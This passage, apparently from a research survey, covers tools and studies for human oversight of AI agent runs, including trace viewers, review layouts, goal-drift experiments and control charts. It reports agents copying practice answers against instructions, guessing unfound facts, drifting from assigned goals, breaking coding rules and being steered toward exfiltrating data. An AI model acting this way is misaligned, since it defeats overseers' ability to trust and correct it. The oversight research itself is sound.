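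The method would have trouble with the test-suite run. The command at 14:31 may be just "run the tests", because the test runner itself opens the stored results. Exact matching would then find no link, since the file's name isn't in the command, and the most important line in the graph would depend on the two less reliable methods. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 dependencies by hand in 10 traces to check the program's accuracy, but they haven't yet reported an error rate or tested it on very long traces. Another system, PROV-AGENT, records dependencies while the agent works, which requires less guessing, but somebody has to instrument the framework beforehand.

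### What existing tools offer

The tools in the table differ most in whether they let an overseer intervene. Observability products receive records from the agent, which gives an overseer no way to redirect it. Several research prototypes can also send instructions back to the agent. The entries for AGDebugger and AgentLens are based on brief descriptions by Zhao and colleagues, and the entry for Graph of Trace is based on one by Suh and colleagues. A dash marks a point those descriptions don't cover.

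| Tool | Live or after the run | Overview | Comparison across runs | Intervention | Tested with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect's log viewer | Both | Message histories and scores | In code or separate charts | Not in the viewer | None reported |
| Honeycomb | Both | Timeline of each conversation | Cost and performance | No | None reported |
| Braintrust | Both | Merged thread or timeline | Between experiments | No | None reported |
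| AgentGUI | Both | All agents, plus a timeline for each | No dedicated view | Messages, new task text, change of model | 8 people |
| AGDebugger | Live | – | – | Editing messages, resets | – |
| AgentLens | After | Histories of simulated agents | – | No | – |
| AgentTrails | After | Tool use in each run | Merged graph | No | Worked examples only |
| Graph of Trace | Live | Graph of research steps | – | – | Expert evaluation |

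Inspect's log viewer shows message histories and scoring decisions, but comparing runs requires processing the log files with code, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Log Viewer* page. The institute's *Analysis* page also lists a charting tool. A companion program, Inspect Scout, uses language models to search transcripts and can import them from Claude Code and other products.

AgentTrails has the most developed comparison of runs. Its overview is a grid with one row per run and one column per tool, which shows how often each run used each tool. The user can select several runs and merge their graphs, so that similar steps become one point and thicker lines mark dependencies that more runs share. When Wu and colleagues merged three runs of a gene analysis, the best-scoring run followed a direct path and the other two took detours. Merging makes unusual steps easy to find, but it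 only works for tasks that agents have done more than once, so it can't help the developer with the slow test suite, who has a single run.

Experts who evaluated Graph of Trace found its graph more interpretable and usable than raw dialogue and logs, but a display can score well on both measures without helping anyone find more faults.

### What the AgentGUI study measured

AgentGUI shows running agents as workers at desks in a cartoon office. The user can open a desk to see an activity feed, a wall-clock timeline, a console with the agent's commands, and a log of model calls with their token counts. Another tab previews the agent's files. The user can interrupt the agent with a message, rewrite its task, or hand the job to a different model. The software can also audit the work automatically.

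Zhao and colleagues tested whether people understand a trace better with this interface than with the Hermes agent's standard dashboard, which contained the same kinds of information. They recorded four runs of 19 to 40 minutes in which an agent either trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical questions. Eight participants each examined two runs, one in each interface, and answered 14 or 15 questions per run. The questions covered what the agent did overall, how it spent its time, which files it produced, which commands it ran and how it debugged.

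| | AgentGUI | Hermes dashboard | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds | 0.023 |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% | 0.031 |

Participants gained the most speed with AgentGUI on questions about files (74 seconds faster) and the use of time (59 seconds faster). The p-value for the use of time was 0.008, the lowest possible in this test with eight people, which means that all eight were faster with AgentGUI. This result is therefore fairly convincing despite the small sample. It also makes sense, because AgentGUI charts the time breakdown, while users of the dashboard had to work it out from timestamps. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

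The gain in accuracy is less certain. One score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average, which would otherwise have been about 84%. The researchers also say their participants were few and rather similar to one another.

A bigger limitation for oversight is that the quiz told participants where to find the relevant information. The study therefore measured how quickly and correctly people look something up once they have a question. An overseer who doesn't suspect that tests are missing wouldn't think to check for them and has no hint about which tab to open.

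In one of the recorded runs, the agent copied the answers to the practice questions into its prompt, which its instructions prohibited. The prompt then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. Zhao and colleagues could have given people a harder test by showing them this run without any hints and asking whether they would accept the result.

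## Layouts for reviewing a finished run

The participants in the AgentGUI study by Zhao and colleagues knew what they were looking for. People reviewing a finished run usually start with the vaguer question of whether the result is right. In 2026, three research programs tested whether a new layout helps these reviewers. In the first, people caught no more errors than before. In the second, they made twice as many correct judgments. In the third, they felt that they understood the run much better, but that program didn't measure whether they caught errors. The programs differed in the faults people faced, the display they compared the new layout with, and what they counted as success.

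### Errors that a full trace doesn't reveal

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. Its trace lists every action, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. In one, they had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Participants found the trace long and repetitive,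 and one said it was hard to return to it after missing something.

### Flowcharts, citations and requirement lists

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand and kept the full trace available beside them. The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order as boxes. The *citation* display was a short written account with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.

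The third display, a *requirement list*, had two parts, requirements and assumptions. Requirements are conditions the answer must meet, such as a train ticket being for a Friday, and someone can write them before the run. Assumptions are choices the agent made during the run that affect the answer, such as assuming that a person buying a museum membership won't bring guests.

Participants judged three finished answers with each display, two of them wrong:

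| Display | Wrong answers caught | Sound answers accepted | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirement list | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each display had its own tasks, so the requirement list may have had easier ones. Participants also took longest with the list and consulted the full trace eight times while using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some complained that the list took the answer out of context, but that may have been useful if it led them to check the trace.

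People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows little except the process. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page, and the box for that step looks the same whether or not the agent read the page correctly.

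### The same errors missed, with more confidence

The third study combined the requirement list and the full trace in one interface. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the matching text and screenshot. A green check mark meant the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark meant it was unknown whether it had, and a red cross meant the answer contradicted the requirement. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

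Accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary interface to 77% with the new one, or from 35 to 37 of 48 judgments. The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report for each kind of answer imply that both additional correct judgments were of sound answers. People wrongly rejected two sound answers with the ordinary interface and none with the new one. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

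Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, did change:

| Judgment | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Caught a wrong answer | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Accepted a sound answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

With the ordinary interface, people who accepted an answer were clearly less confident when it was wrong, so a hesitant "yes" was a reason to look again. With the new interface, that difference disappeared. The increase in confidence when people missed errors is uncertain, because there were only 11 misses in each condition and the 95% interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. The evidence that people caught errors faster with the new interface (in 230 seconds instead of 271) is even weaker, because the interval for that difference includes zero.

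The check marks are a likely cause of the extra confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own reasoning, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the list showed a green mark. This made the agent's claim look like the result of an inspection. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident" because of the mark. Another accepted answers because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. But the study had no version of the interface without the marks, so their effect can't be separated from that of the other changes.

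The test may also have hidden a benefit. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which few people would do for an everyday request. Others checked the parts that were easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

### Workflow graphs

A graph did much better in the experiment in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Their prototype, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a *workflow graph*, in which each box is an operation and each arrow shows data passing from one to another.

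The program first matches the tool calls in the trace to a catalog of known operations and saves an example of each one's output. A language model then drafts the workflow and lists the source of each operation's input. Finally, a compiler turns that list into arrows and checks that every operation exists and that outputs fit the inputs they feed. If a check fails, the model gets one more attempt. A reviewer can open any box to see its inputs, settings and outputs, and can rerun that step alone. Since the arrows come from the model's draft, a missing arrow may be the model's mistake rather than the agent's. The researchers checked the translation only on the tasks in their study.

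Twenty regular users of AI agents reviewed recorded runs in 46 sessions. In each session, they read a workplace scenario and judged whether the agent had done the job. They had the graph in half the sessions, and only the prompt, a checklist of completed steps and the final output in the other half. They were right in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

| Fault | Right without the graph | Right with the graph |
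|---|---|---|
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a résumé as a European location | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Relevant and irrelevant articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| No step wrote the non-fiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to remove duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

Seven of the eight additional correct judgments were about the last three faults, which were in the structure of the work. The graph helped little with the fictional place, because the reviewer still had to read the résumé and suspect that a place name in it was made up.

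Two of these faults were omissions from the graph, and participants caught one far more often than the other. Everyone noticed that the books were missing a branch. The scenario called for three sheets, and one participant counted two branches and concluded that there should be a third. But four of six participants overlooked the missing arrow from the old reviews. Omissions seem to be much easier to notice when the reviewer knows how many things to expect.

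How people used the graph also mattered. They were right in 17 of the 23 sessions where they compared one source with another, such as the prompt with the output, or a rerun step with the final result. They were right in 1 of the 10 sessions where they looked only at the output, neither of the 2 where they looked only at the graph, and 4 of the 8 where they looked at both without comparing them.

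Participants compared sources only slightly more often with the graph (13 sessions) than without it (10), but comparison succeeded more often with the graph, in 11 of 13 sessions rather than 6 of 10. This doesn't prove that comparing sources causes success. Careful people may both compare more and judge better, and some participants may have started comparing because they already suspected something.

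A bigger weakness is that every run contained an error. A participant who rejected everything would have scored perfectly, so the study couldn't measure false alarms. Some of the gain may have come from the graph making people more suspicious, and these results can't distinguish that from people getting better at finding errors. The tasks were also short, based on workflows with at most ten steps in a row. A missing arrow would be much harder to spot in a graph of a 500-step run.

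### Trees of decisions and abandoned paths

A workflow graph shows what the agent did, but a reviewer may also need to know what it decided against. Suh and colleagues designed Atlas to show this for research runs. Its main display is a tree with the research goal at the root. Each node is one agent turn, and the branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, and why. Clicking a node opens a card that shows what the agent did, what it produced and how the step was meant to serve the goal.

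The same canvas also holds the papers, hypotheses, experiments, findings and syntheses from the run. The reviewer can arrange them as a list, a timeline, clusters by topic, a comparison table, a two-axis plot or a graph of how they relate. Each item links back to the decision that led to it, and the selection carries over when the view changes. In the researchers' example, a reviewer notices that one cluster has few papers, switches to the tree, and finds that the agent dropped the topic because it considered the question too vague.

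Fourteen researchers each reviewed two runs on questions from their own work, one in Atlas and one with a chat window and a file viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items. The chat log described the same abandoned paths as the tree in Atlas, so this was a fairer test of layout than if only Atlas had shown those details.

Participants' median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat. Their median rating for making sense of what the run had produced was 6.0 with Atlas and 4.0 with the chat. They reported a workload of 8.8 on a 20-point scale with Atlas, compared with 12.0 with the chat. All 14 preferred Atlas for seeing what the agent had decided and why, and felt more confident about what to do next.

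These results are all self-reported. Participants had to find a decision they would have made differently, but the researchers didn't plant faults or score the answers. The researchers acknowledge that the study doesn't establish whether Atlas makes checking more accurate. The participants' higher confidence could be well founded, or it could be misplaced, like that of people who missed errors when using the requirement list.

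The best evidence that the tree can expose an error comes from a week in which six of the participants used Atlas for their own work. One had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never managed to retrieve the dataset. This is only one case, but it is an important kind of error, and comparing the summary with the tree revealed it.

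The tree relies on notes about decisions that the agent writes during the run, so it may omit a choice that the agent never recorded as a decision. In the interviews that preceded the design, one researcher said they had discovered by accident that an agent had fixed a sample size at 20 instead of 2,000. If an agent treats a number like that as a detail of the code, the tree can look complete without it. In some phases, the agent is also instructed to list two or three options it has put off, so the number of such branches partly reflects a quota.

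### Why the results differ

The results for Atlas don't conflict with the others. People can feel much better informed and still catch the same number of errors, which is roughly what happened in the final study of the requirement list.

The two studies that did measure judgments are harder to reconcile, since a diagram came last in one and doubled the success rate in the other. Their different baselines explain part of this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave everyone the full trace, so their final study tested a new way of presenting it. Wu and colleagues compared the graph with a chat window that lacked the inputs and outputs of individual steps, so participants using the graph had more information as well as a different layout. We can't tell from the study how much each contributed.

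The faults also differed between the studies. In the web tasks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe, the agent tended to guess a number it couldn't find, or to miss part of a page. A box marked "find youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or made it up. Most of the faults in the Trace2Flow study were wrong or missing connections, and a graph displays connections directly.

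### Does the layout have to fit the fault?

This suggests that a layout improves detection when it makes the particular fault visible, and that otherwise a tidy process or a green check mark mainly makes reviewers more confident. Two further experiments allow a rough test of this hypothesis.

*DiLLS* (2026) describes a layered summary for multi-agent runs. The top layer shows each plan and whether its actions succeeded, the next shows the operations within an action, and the last holds the raw log. Twelve developers had 20 minutes per run to find out why it had gone wrong. They reported 3.67 failures on average with the summary and 2.25 with a plain log. The gain was largest for poor plans and skipped actions, as expected, because the summary puts the plan next to what the agents did. The developers were also more confident with the summary, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.4.

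There was no answer key, however, so some of the additional failures may have been false alarms. With the summary, all three people who reviewed a run agreed on 58% of the failures, compared with 20% with the log. They may have agreed because they were right, or because they followed the same status labels to the same parts of the run. The labels were based on the agents' own assessment of their progress.

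*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides less relevant evidence. In the experiment, 125 students each saw ten short solutions to school math problems in one of four randomly assigned layouts. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error.

| Layout | Judged correctly | Found the faulty step |
|---|---|---|
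| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Text in steps, with colored values | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Program-like code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The second column is more convincing than the first, where anyone who marked all ten solutions as wrong would have scored 90%. If a layout helped only with the errors it suits, a graph should help more with a missing step than with a multiplication mistake. Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between the layouts for any of the nine types of error. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, because with about 31 people per layout and one example of each type per person, they could have detected only large differences.

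The three new layouts also didn't differ significantly from one another in how many solutions people judged correctly. All three put a summary of the problem beside the solution and gave each quantity its own color, and these shared features may account for most of the layouts' effect. They let the student compare each step with the original problem. A solution of four to seven steps contains everything needed for that comparison, but a six-hour agent run rarely does.

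The first half of the hypothesis is therefore too narrow. A layout can help with many kinds of fault if it places the requirement beside the evidence, and drawing the faulty structure directly is one way to do that. The second half, about false confidence, is plausible but has little support, mostly the 11 missed errors per condition in one study and the reasons its participants gave.

### One defect in five layouts

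The test-suite agent's silent defect shows how much the choice of layout can matter. The new test runner reuses old results even when a configuration file has changed. A reviewer who opens the run after 15:00 might see this:

| Layout | What it shows about the edit | How the defect appears |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | Measure suite → reuse stored results → run tests → move slow tests → run tests | It doesn't. Every box is a sensible step. |
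| Citations | "The suite now runs in 9 minutes", linked to the test output | It doesn't. The linked output is genuine. |
| Requirement list | Requirement: results still valid after any change ✓. Assumption: only code changes can affect a test. | The assumption states it, but the check mark denies it. |
| Workflow graph | Code files → find changes → choose tests to rerun | As a missing arrow from the configuration files |
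| Decision tree | Pursued: reuse stored results. Ruled out: run tests in parallel. | Only if the agent recorded what counts as a change |

The flowchart and the citations would probably do harm here, because everything in them is true and reassuring. The graph contains the evidence, but only as a missing arrow, the kind of sign that four of six people overlooked. Drawing the configuration files as an unconnected box would help, but someone would have to list every input that can affect a test.

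The same layouts would perform quite differently on the 36 tests that the agent moved out of the suite. A decision tree would show the move as a branch, a graph would show an arrow to a nightly job that never runs, and a requirement list with a count would show 1,204 of 1,240 tests.

The requirement list is the only layout in the table that can state the configuration defect in words, but it can also hide the defect better than any other. If the agent sets the check mark, it will be green because all the tests passed. The agent is also unlikely to list the assumption, since it would probably have fixed its runner if it had realized the runner depended on it. Another model or a person therefore has to add the assumption to the list.

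## Making slow drift visible

Drift is harder to display than a missing arrow or an unchecked requirement because it develops over many steps instead of appearing at one point in a run. People also tend to miss gradual change while it is happening. A display for drift therefore needs a measure that a program can take repeatedly and a fixed baseline to compare it with.

### Four kinds of drift

An agent can drift in its goal, its scope, its standards or its methods, and each kind leaves a different trace:

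| Drift in | Example from the test-suite job | Measurable trace |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The agent keeps cutting the running time but no longer checks that every test still runs | Share of steps that serve each stated requirement |
| Scope | The agent starts editing the application as well as its tests | Share of edits outside the named files |
| Standards | Retries go from none to one to three | Tests skipped, retries allowed, time limits raised |
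| Methods | The agent relies on stored results instead of running the tests | Mix of tools in each hour, share of results that are fresh |

Scope drift is the easiest to measure, since most harnesses log the name of each file that the agent edits directly. Drift in standards can often be measured by counting. Goal drift is the hardest to measure, because it requires judging which requirement a step serves. A scanner (a language model given a written question) usually makes that judgment, and it can be wrong. The kinds of drift also overlap. For example, moving 36 tests to a nightly job lowers a standard, and it may be the first sign that the goal has changed.

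An agent's methods can drift while its results stay the same. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that always approves 73% of credit applications but gradually starts approving them for different reasons, so a chart of the approval rate would stay flat. The paper proposes also charting changes in the agent's written reasoning, and treats a large shift as grounds for a review rather than proof of a problem. This caution is sensible because written reasoning can omit what caused a decision.

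He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, divide drift differently, into role (what the agent may do), goal, and evidence (what its claims rest on). They also tested whether drift can be detected from single steps. In their test runs, an attacker had steered an agent toward aims such as copying data out of a system, using only legitimate tools. Nine measures of individual steps, each calculated with three language models, separated these runs from sound ones poorly. The best scored 73% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. When a language model instead rated the finished runs on role, goal and evidence, the scores were 97% to 99%. Those ratings had the benefit of hindsight, but the gap is large and supports measuring the run as a whole.

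### The 2025 goal-drift experiments

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made goal drift measurable by building a simulation in which every action reveals the goal behind it. A language model managed a portfolio for a fictional firm. Its system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of its context, set a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Some stocks suited that goal, and the others suited a competing one, such as maximizing profit. During the simulation, the model received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news about successful competitors. These messages contained arguments for the competing goal but no instruction to adopt it.

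The drift score compares the agent's behavior with and without pressure. If the agent invests 80% of its available budget in the right stocks without pressure and 60% with pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The researchers ran each setting with 20 random seeds on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was emissions. With the profit goal, the two models generally considered more capable drifted most. Telling the model that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

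In a harder version, the agent's instructions were to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a 16-step phase, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Agents failed to sell stocks they should no longer have held more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind. A trace lists only what an agent did, so it has no entry for a sale that never happened. To show this kind of drift, a chart has to plot the state of the work, here the portfolio, as well as the actions.

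In nearly every case, filling the context with meaningless text of the same length produced much less drift than a real temporary phase did, so distance from the instruction explains little of the drift. The researchers concluded that the agents were mostly continuing the pattern of their earlier steps, though they called part of this evidence only suggestive. They also warned against using the simulation to compare future models, since it was already too easy for the best model tested.

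### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. These newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps under the same kind of pressure.

The models were less reliable when they took over another model's work. The researchers gave each model the record of a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, then let it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually seemed to recognize the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test with a temporary goal. Several other models invested new money correctly but kept the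 old holdings, the same drift through inaction as in 2025.

Some of this drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered fully when told in the prompt that the budget included stocks already held, and struggled otherwise. An overseer who sees a measure moving the wrong way should reread the instructions as well as the trace.

In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps without sending the model a message about it. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently carried on with the old goal. A trace viewer that lets a person rewrite an agent's task partway through should therefore show whether the agent's behavior changed afterwards.

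The new study changed the score as well. The 2025 version added up investments over the whole evaluation, so a late change barely moved it. Menon and colleagues scored what the agent held at each step:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in right stocks − money in wrong stocks) / total budget

This score is 0 when all the money is in the right stocks and 1 when it is all in the wrong ones. It can return to 0 if the agent corrects itself. Designers of a live display face the same choice, and a score for the current state is more useful to someone deciding whether to intervene.

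The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents were told to put insured patients first, while messages and deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Every model except Qwen3-235B recovered well when it took over from the record of an agent that had drifted, though each setting had only five random seeds. Many people would prefer the "drifting" agent here. A drift score only measures departure from an instruction, so an overseer can't use it to judge whether the instruction was good.

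### Drift in coding agents

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in software. Each run consisted of 12 programming requests in random order, with a standing rule that applied to all of them. One such rule was to use a stored login for speed instead of checking it again before each sensitive operation. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 ten times in each condition.

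GPT-5 mini drifted little when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed. When the rule favored speed and the comments appealed to security, it broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth request it did so in every run. An overseer who checked only the first few requests could have concluded that the agent was following its instructions.

To measure whether the agent had kept the rule, a program searched the new code for a telltale piece of text, such as the command that checks the login. The researchers found this more reliable than asking a language model to look for intentional violations. But a count of broken rules doesn't distinguish drift from incompetence. Violations by two of the models also increased over time in one condition without any persuasive comments, and the researchers think the agents may simply have failed to follow the rule.

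Twelve requests are still far fewer than the steps in a six-hour run. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 real coding sessions from Claude Code and Codex, some with thousands of turns, and found that even leading models can drift from their usual assistant style after long sessions. A change in style is weaker evidence than a broken rule, because an agent can sound different and still do the job well.

A benchmark by He and colleagues comes closer to what an overseer needs. It contains pairs of runs that start identically, but then one stays on the task and the other drifts from a marked step. The tasks involve using a desktop computer, answering questions about financial documents and querying patient records. Before a run begins, their monitor lists what the task requires. At each step, a language model fills in a form about what the agent did, and a fixed formula turns the forms into running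 scores for role, goal and evidence. An overseer can replay the scores and see which answers on the forms raised them.

With the two larger language models tested, the monitor scored above 93% on each set of tasks, on a measure that penalizes both missed drift and false alarms. It did worse on agents that only looked busy, such as by repeating checks that proved nothing or continuing after the job was done. The researchers created these failures for the benchmark, so the monitor may do worse on drift that develops on its own.

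### Three control charts

Once a program produces a measure for each stretch of a run, someone has to decide how much change is too much. Factories have faced the same problem for about a century and use *control charts*, which plot a measure over time with limits that separate ordinary variation from a real change.

Suppose a program divides the six-hour run into 36 windows of ten minutes and records one value, x(t), for each. The baseline supplies a normal average, μ₀, and a standard deviation, σ, which describes how much the measure usually varies. Each value then becomes a distance from normal:

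z(t) = (x(t) − μ₀) / σ

A *Shewhart chart* tests each window separately. It signals when z(t) goes above 3 or below −3, the "three-sigma" limits. A single extreme value triggers a signal immediately, but a long series of slightly high values may not.

An *exponentially weighted moving average* gives the newest value a weight of λ and lets older ones fade:

E(t) = λz(t) + (1 − λ)E(t − 1), starting from E(0) = 0

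The chart signals when E(t) passes ±L√(λ/(2 − λ)). The limits are slightly tighter at the start. With the common settings λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the limit is about 0.98. Averaging smooths out random variation, so the chart can use a limit much lower than three.

A *cumulative sum* adds up small excesses over time. As *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes, Page proposed it in 1954:

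S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k), starting from S(0) = 0

The allowance k is usually half the change one wants to catch, so that ordinary variation lets the sum fall back toward zero. The chart signals when S(t) exceeds a threshold h. A second sum tracks decreases.

Engineers compare charts by their average run length, the average number of values until a signal. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when something has. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives these figures for a sudden shift that then persists, with k = 0.5 and h = 5 for the cumulative sum:

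| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | Weighted average | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 40 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The weighted average and the cumulative sum detect small shifts about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, while also raising fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster for large shifts, and according to the chapter, people often run it alongside a cumulative sum.

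With ten-minute windows, a cumulative sum takes an hour and three quarters on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. It takes more than six hours to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and by then the test-suite agent has finished. Shorter windows give more values per hour, but each value varies more. Control charts will therefore be most useful for runs that last days, for a series of similar runs, or for measures that hardly vary when the agent is working properly.

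Control charts are for measures that normally vary, such as the number of retries or the mix of tools the agent uses. A count of missing tests doesn't need one, because the developer asked the agent to keep every check. That count should be zero, so a display can flag the first missing test.

### A slow rise, window by window

The figures above describe sudden shifts, whereas drift builds up. Suppose a measure was steady at its normal value and then rises by 0.1 standard deviations in each window, with no random variation. The last column below compares each window with the average of the ten before it:

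| Window | z(t) | Weighted average | Cumulative sum | Difference from previous ten windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 1.5 | 0.55 |
| 14 | 1.4 | **1.02** | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.11 | **5.5** | 0.55 |
| 30 | **3.0** | 2.60 | 32.5 | 0.55 |

The bold numbers show when each chart reaches its limit. The measure itself doesn't reach three sigma until window 30. The cumulative sum stays at zero through window 5 because the rise hasn't yet exceeded the allowance of 0.5. It then grows by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on in successive windows, and passes 5 at window 15. The weighted average reaches its limit one window earlier.

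The last column never signals because the average of the previous ten windows rises as fast as the measure. The difference between them settles at 0.55 and stays there even after 1,000 windows, when the measure is 100 standard deviations from where it began. A *rolling baseline* like this can catch an abrupt change, but the display needs a *fixed baseline* to catch steady drift.

*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) compared two kinds of drift score in a simulation. A program chose one of six tools at each of 300 steps. From step 50, the share of safe tools it chose gradually fell from 75% to 15%. A score that compared recent steps with the program's own history rose to 0.388, then fell to 0.270 while the drift continued, because the drifted steps had become part of that history. A score with a baseline frozen at the start kept rising.

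The frozen score still ended lower, at 0.217, and the same thing happened in one of the other two scenarios. But the two scores use different formulas, since the frozen one also includes a risk rating for each tool and the delegation depth, which is how many times a task has passed from one agent to another. Their final values therefore can't show which score is better, though the fall in the rolling score does support using a fixed baseline. The frozen score did much better when the drift was in delegation depth, which the rolling score didn't measure. The simulations mainly test the arithmetic, because no language model chose the tools.

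A cumulative sum also shows the overseer where to start reading the trace. When it signals, they can look back to the last window in which it was zero and read from the next one. In the worked example, the sum was last zero in window 5, so they would start at window 6. That is a little late, since the rise began at window 1, but they can skip most of the run before it.

### Noise, streaks and new phases

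Real measures vary randomly, which reduces the cumulative sum's lead but doesn't eliminate it. If the measure in the worked example also varies randomly by one standard deviation, half of the runs will cross the three-sigma limit by window 19 instead of window 30, because a random high value adds to the rise. An appendix to *GeomHerd* (2026) reports a test of both charts on a noisy, steady drift, with limits that gave each a false alarm in about one in ten runs without drift. The median delay was 28 steps for the cumulative sum and 49 for the Shewhart chart. The test used artificial data and the paper calls it a sanity check, but the result matches the theory. For other rates of drift, a designer can calculate the average delay with the software package that Knoth (2024) describes in *Statistical Process Control*.

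Adding charts to a display increases the number of false alarms. One cumulative sum chart with the settings above raises a false alarm every 465 windows on average. Ten such charts tracking unrelated measures would together raise one about every 46 windows, or roughly every eight hours. That rate may be tolerable for one agent but not for fifty.

The baseline is a bigger source of error. An overseer who uses the first hour of a run as the baseline has only six ten-minute windows, and a standard deviation estimated from six values is typically off by about 30%. If the estimate is 30% too low, the three-sigma limit is actually at 2.1 sigma, and a Shewhart chart will raise a false alarm about every 28 windows instead of every 370. An early baseline also includes any drift that started right away. Earlier runs of the same kind of job, if there are any, make a better baseline.

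The standard figures also hold only if each window is independent of the last, which is rarely true of agents. If a slow database causes retries at 11:00, it will probably cause them at 11:10 too. Such streaks look like drift on a chart designed for independent values. *Investigating the performance of the Phase II Hotelling T2 chart* (2025) examined a chart that tracks several measures at once and should raise a false alarm about once every 370 observations. False alarms became more frequent as the observations became more dependent on one another.

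Streaks are especially likely to cause false alarms on accumulating charts. If neighboring windows have a correlation of 0.5 that fades steadily with distance, the random part of a long sum varies about 1.7 times as much as it would with independent windows. *Control Charts in the Presence of Data Correlation* found that a weighted average still detects real shifts in correlated data fairly well, but that doesn't prevent the false alarms. A designer can set the limits from past runs that contain similar streaks, or chart only the part of each value that the previous one doesn't predict.

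The hardest problem is probably distinguishing drift from a legitimate change of phase. The test-suite agent might read code and time tests for an hour and a half before it starts to edit. A fixed baseline for its mix of tools would trigger an alert as soon as it began the edits the developer had asked for. A rolling baseline would adjust to the new phase, but it would also adjust to drift.

One solution is to use earlier jobs to set a separate fixed baseline for each phase. The agent shouldn't be able to reset the baseline by announcing a new phase, since a drifting agent might describe its drift as a new phase. If a person approves the change, the chart can mark the time and keep the old baseline visible. Measures that shouldn't depend on the phase also help. An agent may reasonably read more in the morning and edit more in the afternoon, but the number of missing tests should be zero all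 day.

### Setting the present beside the start

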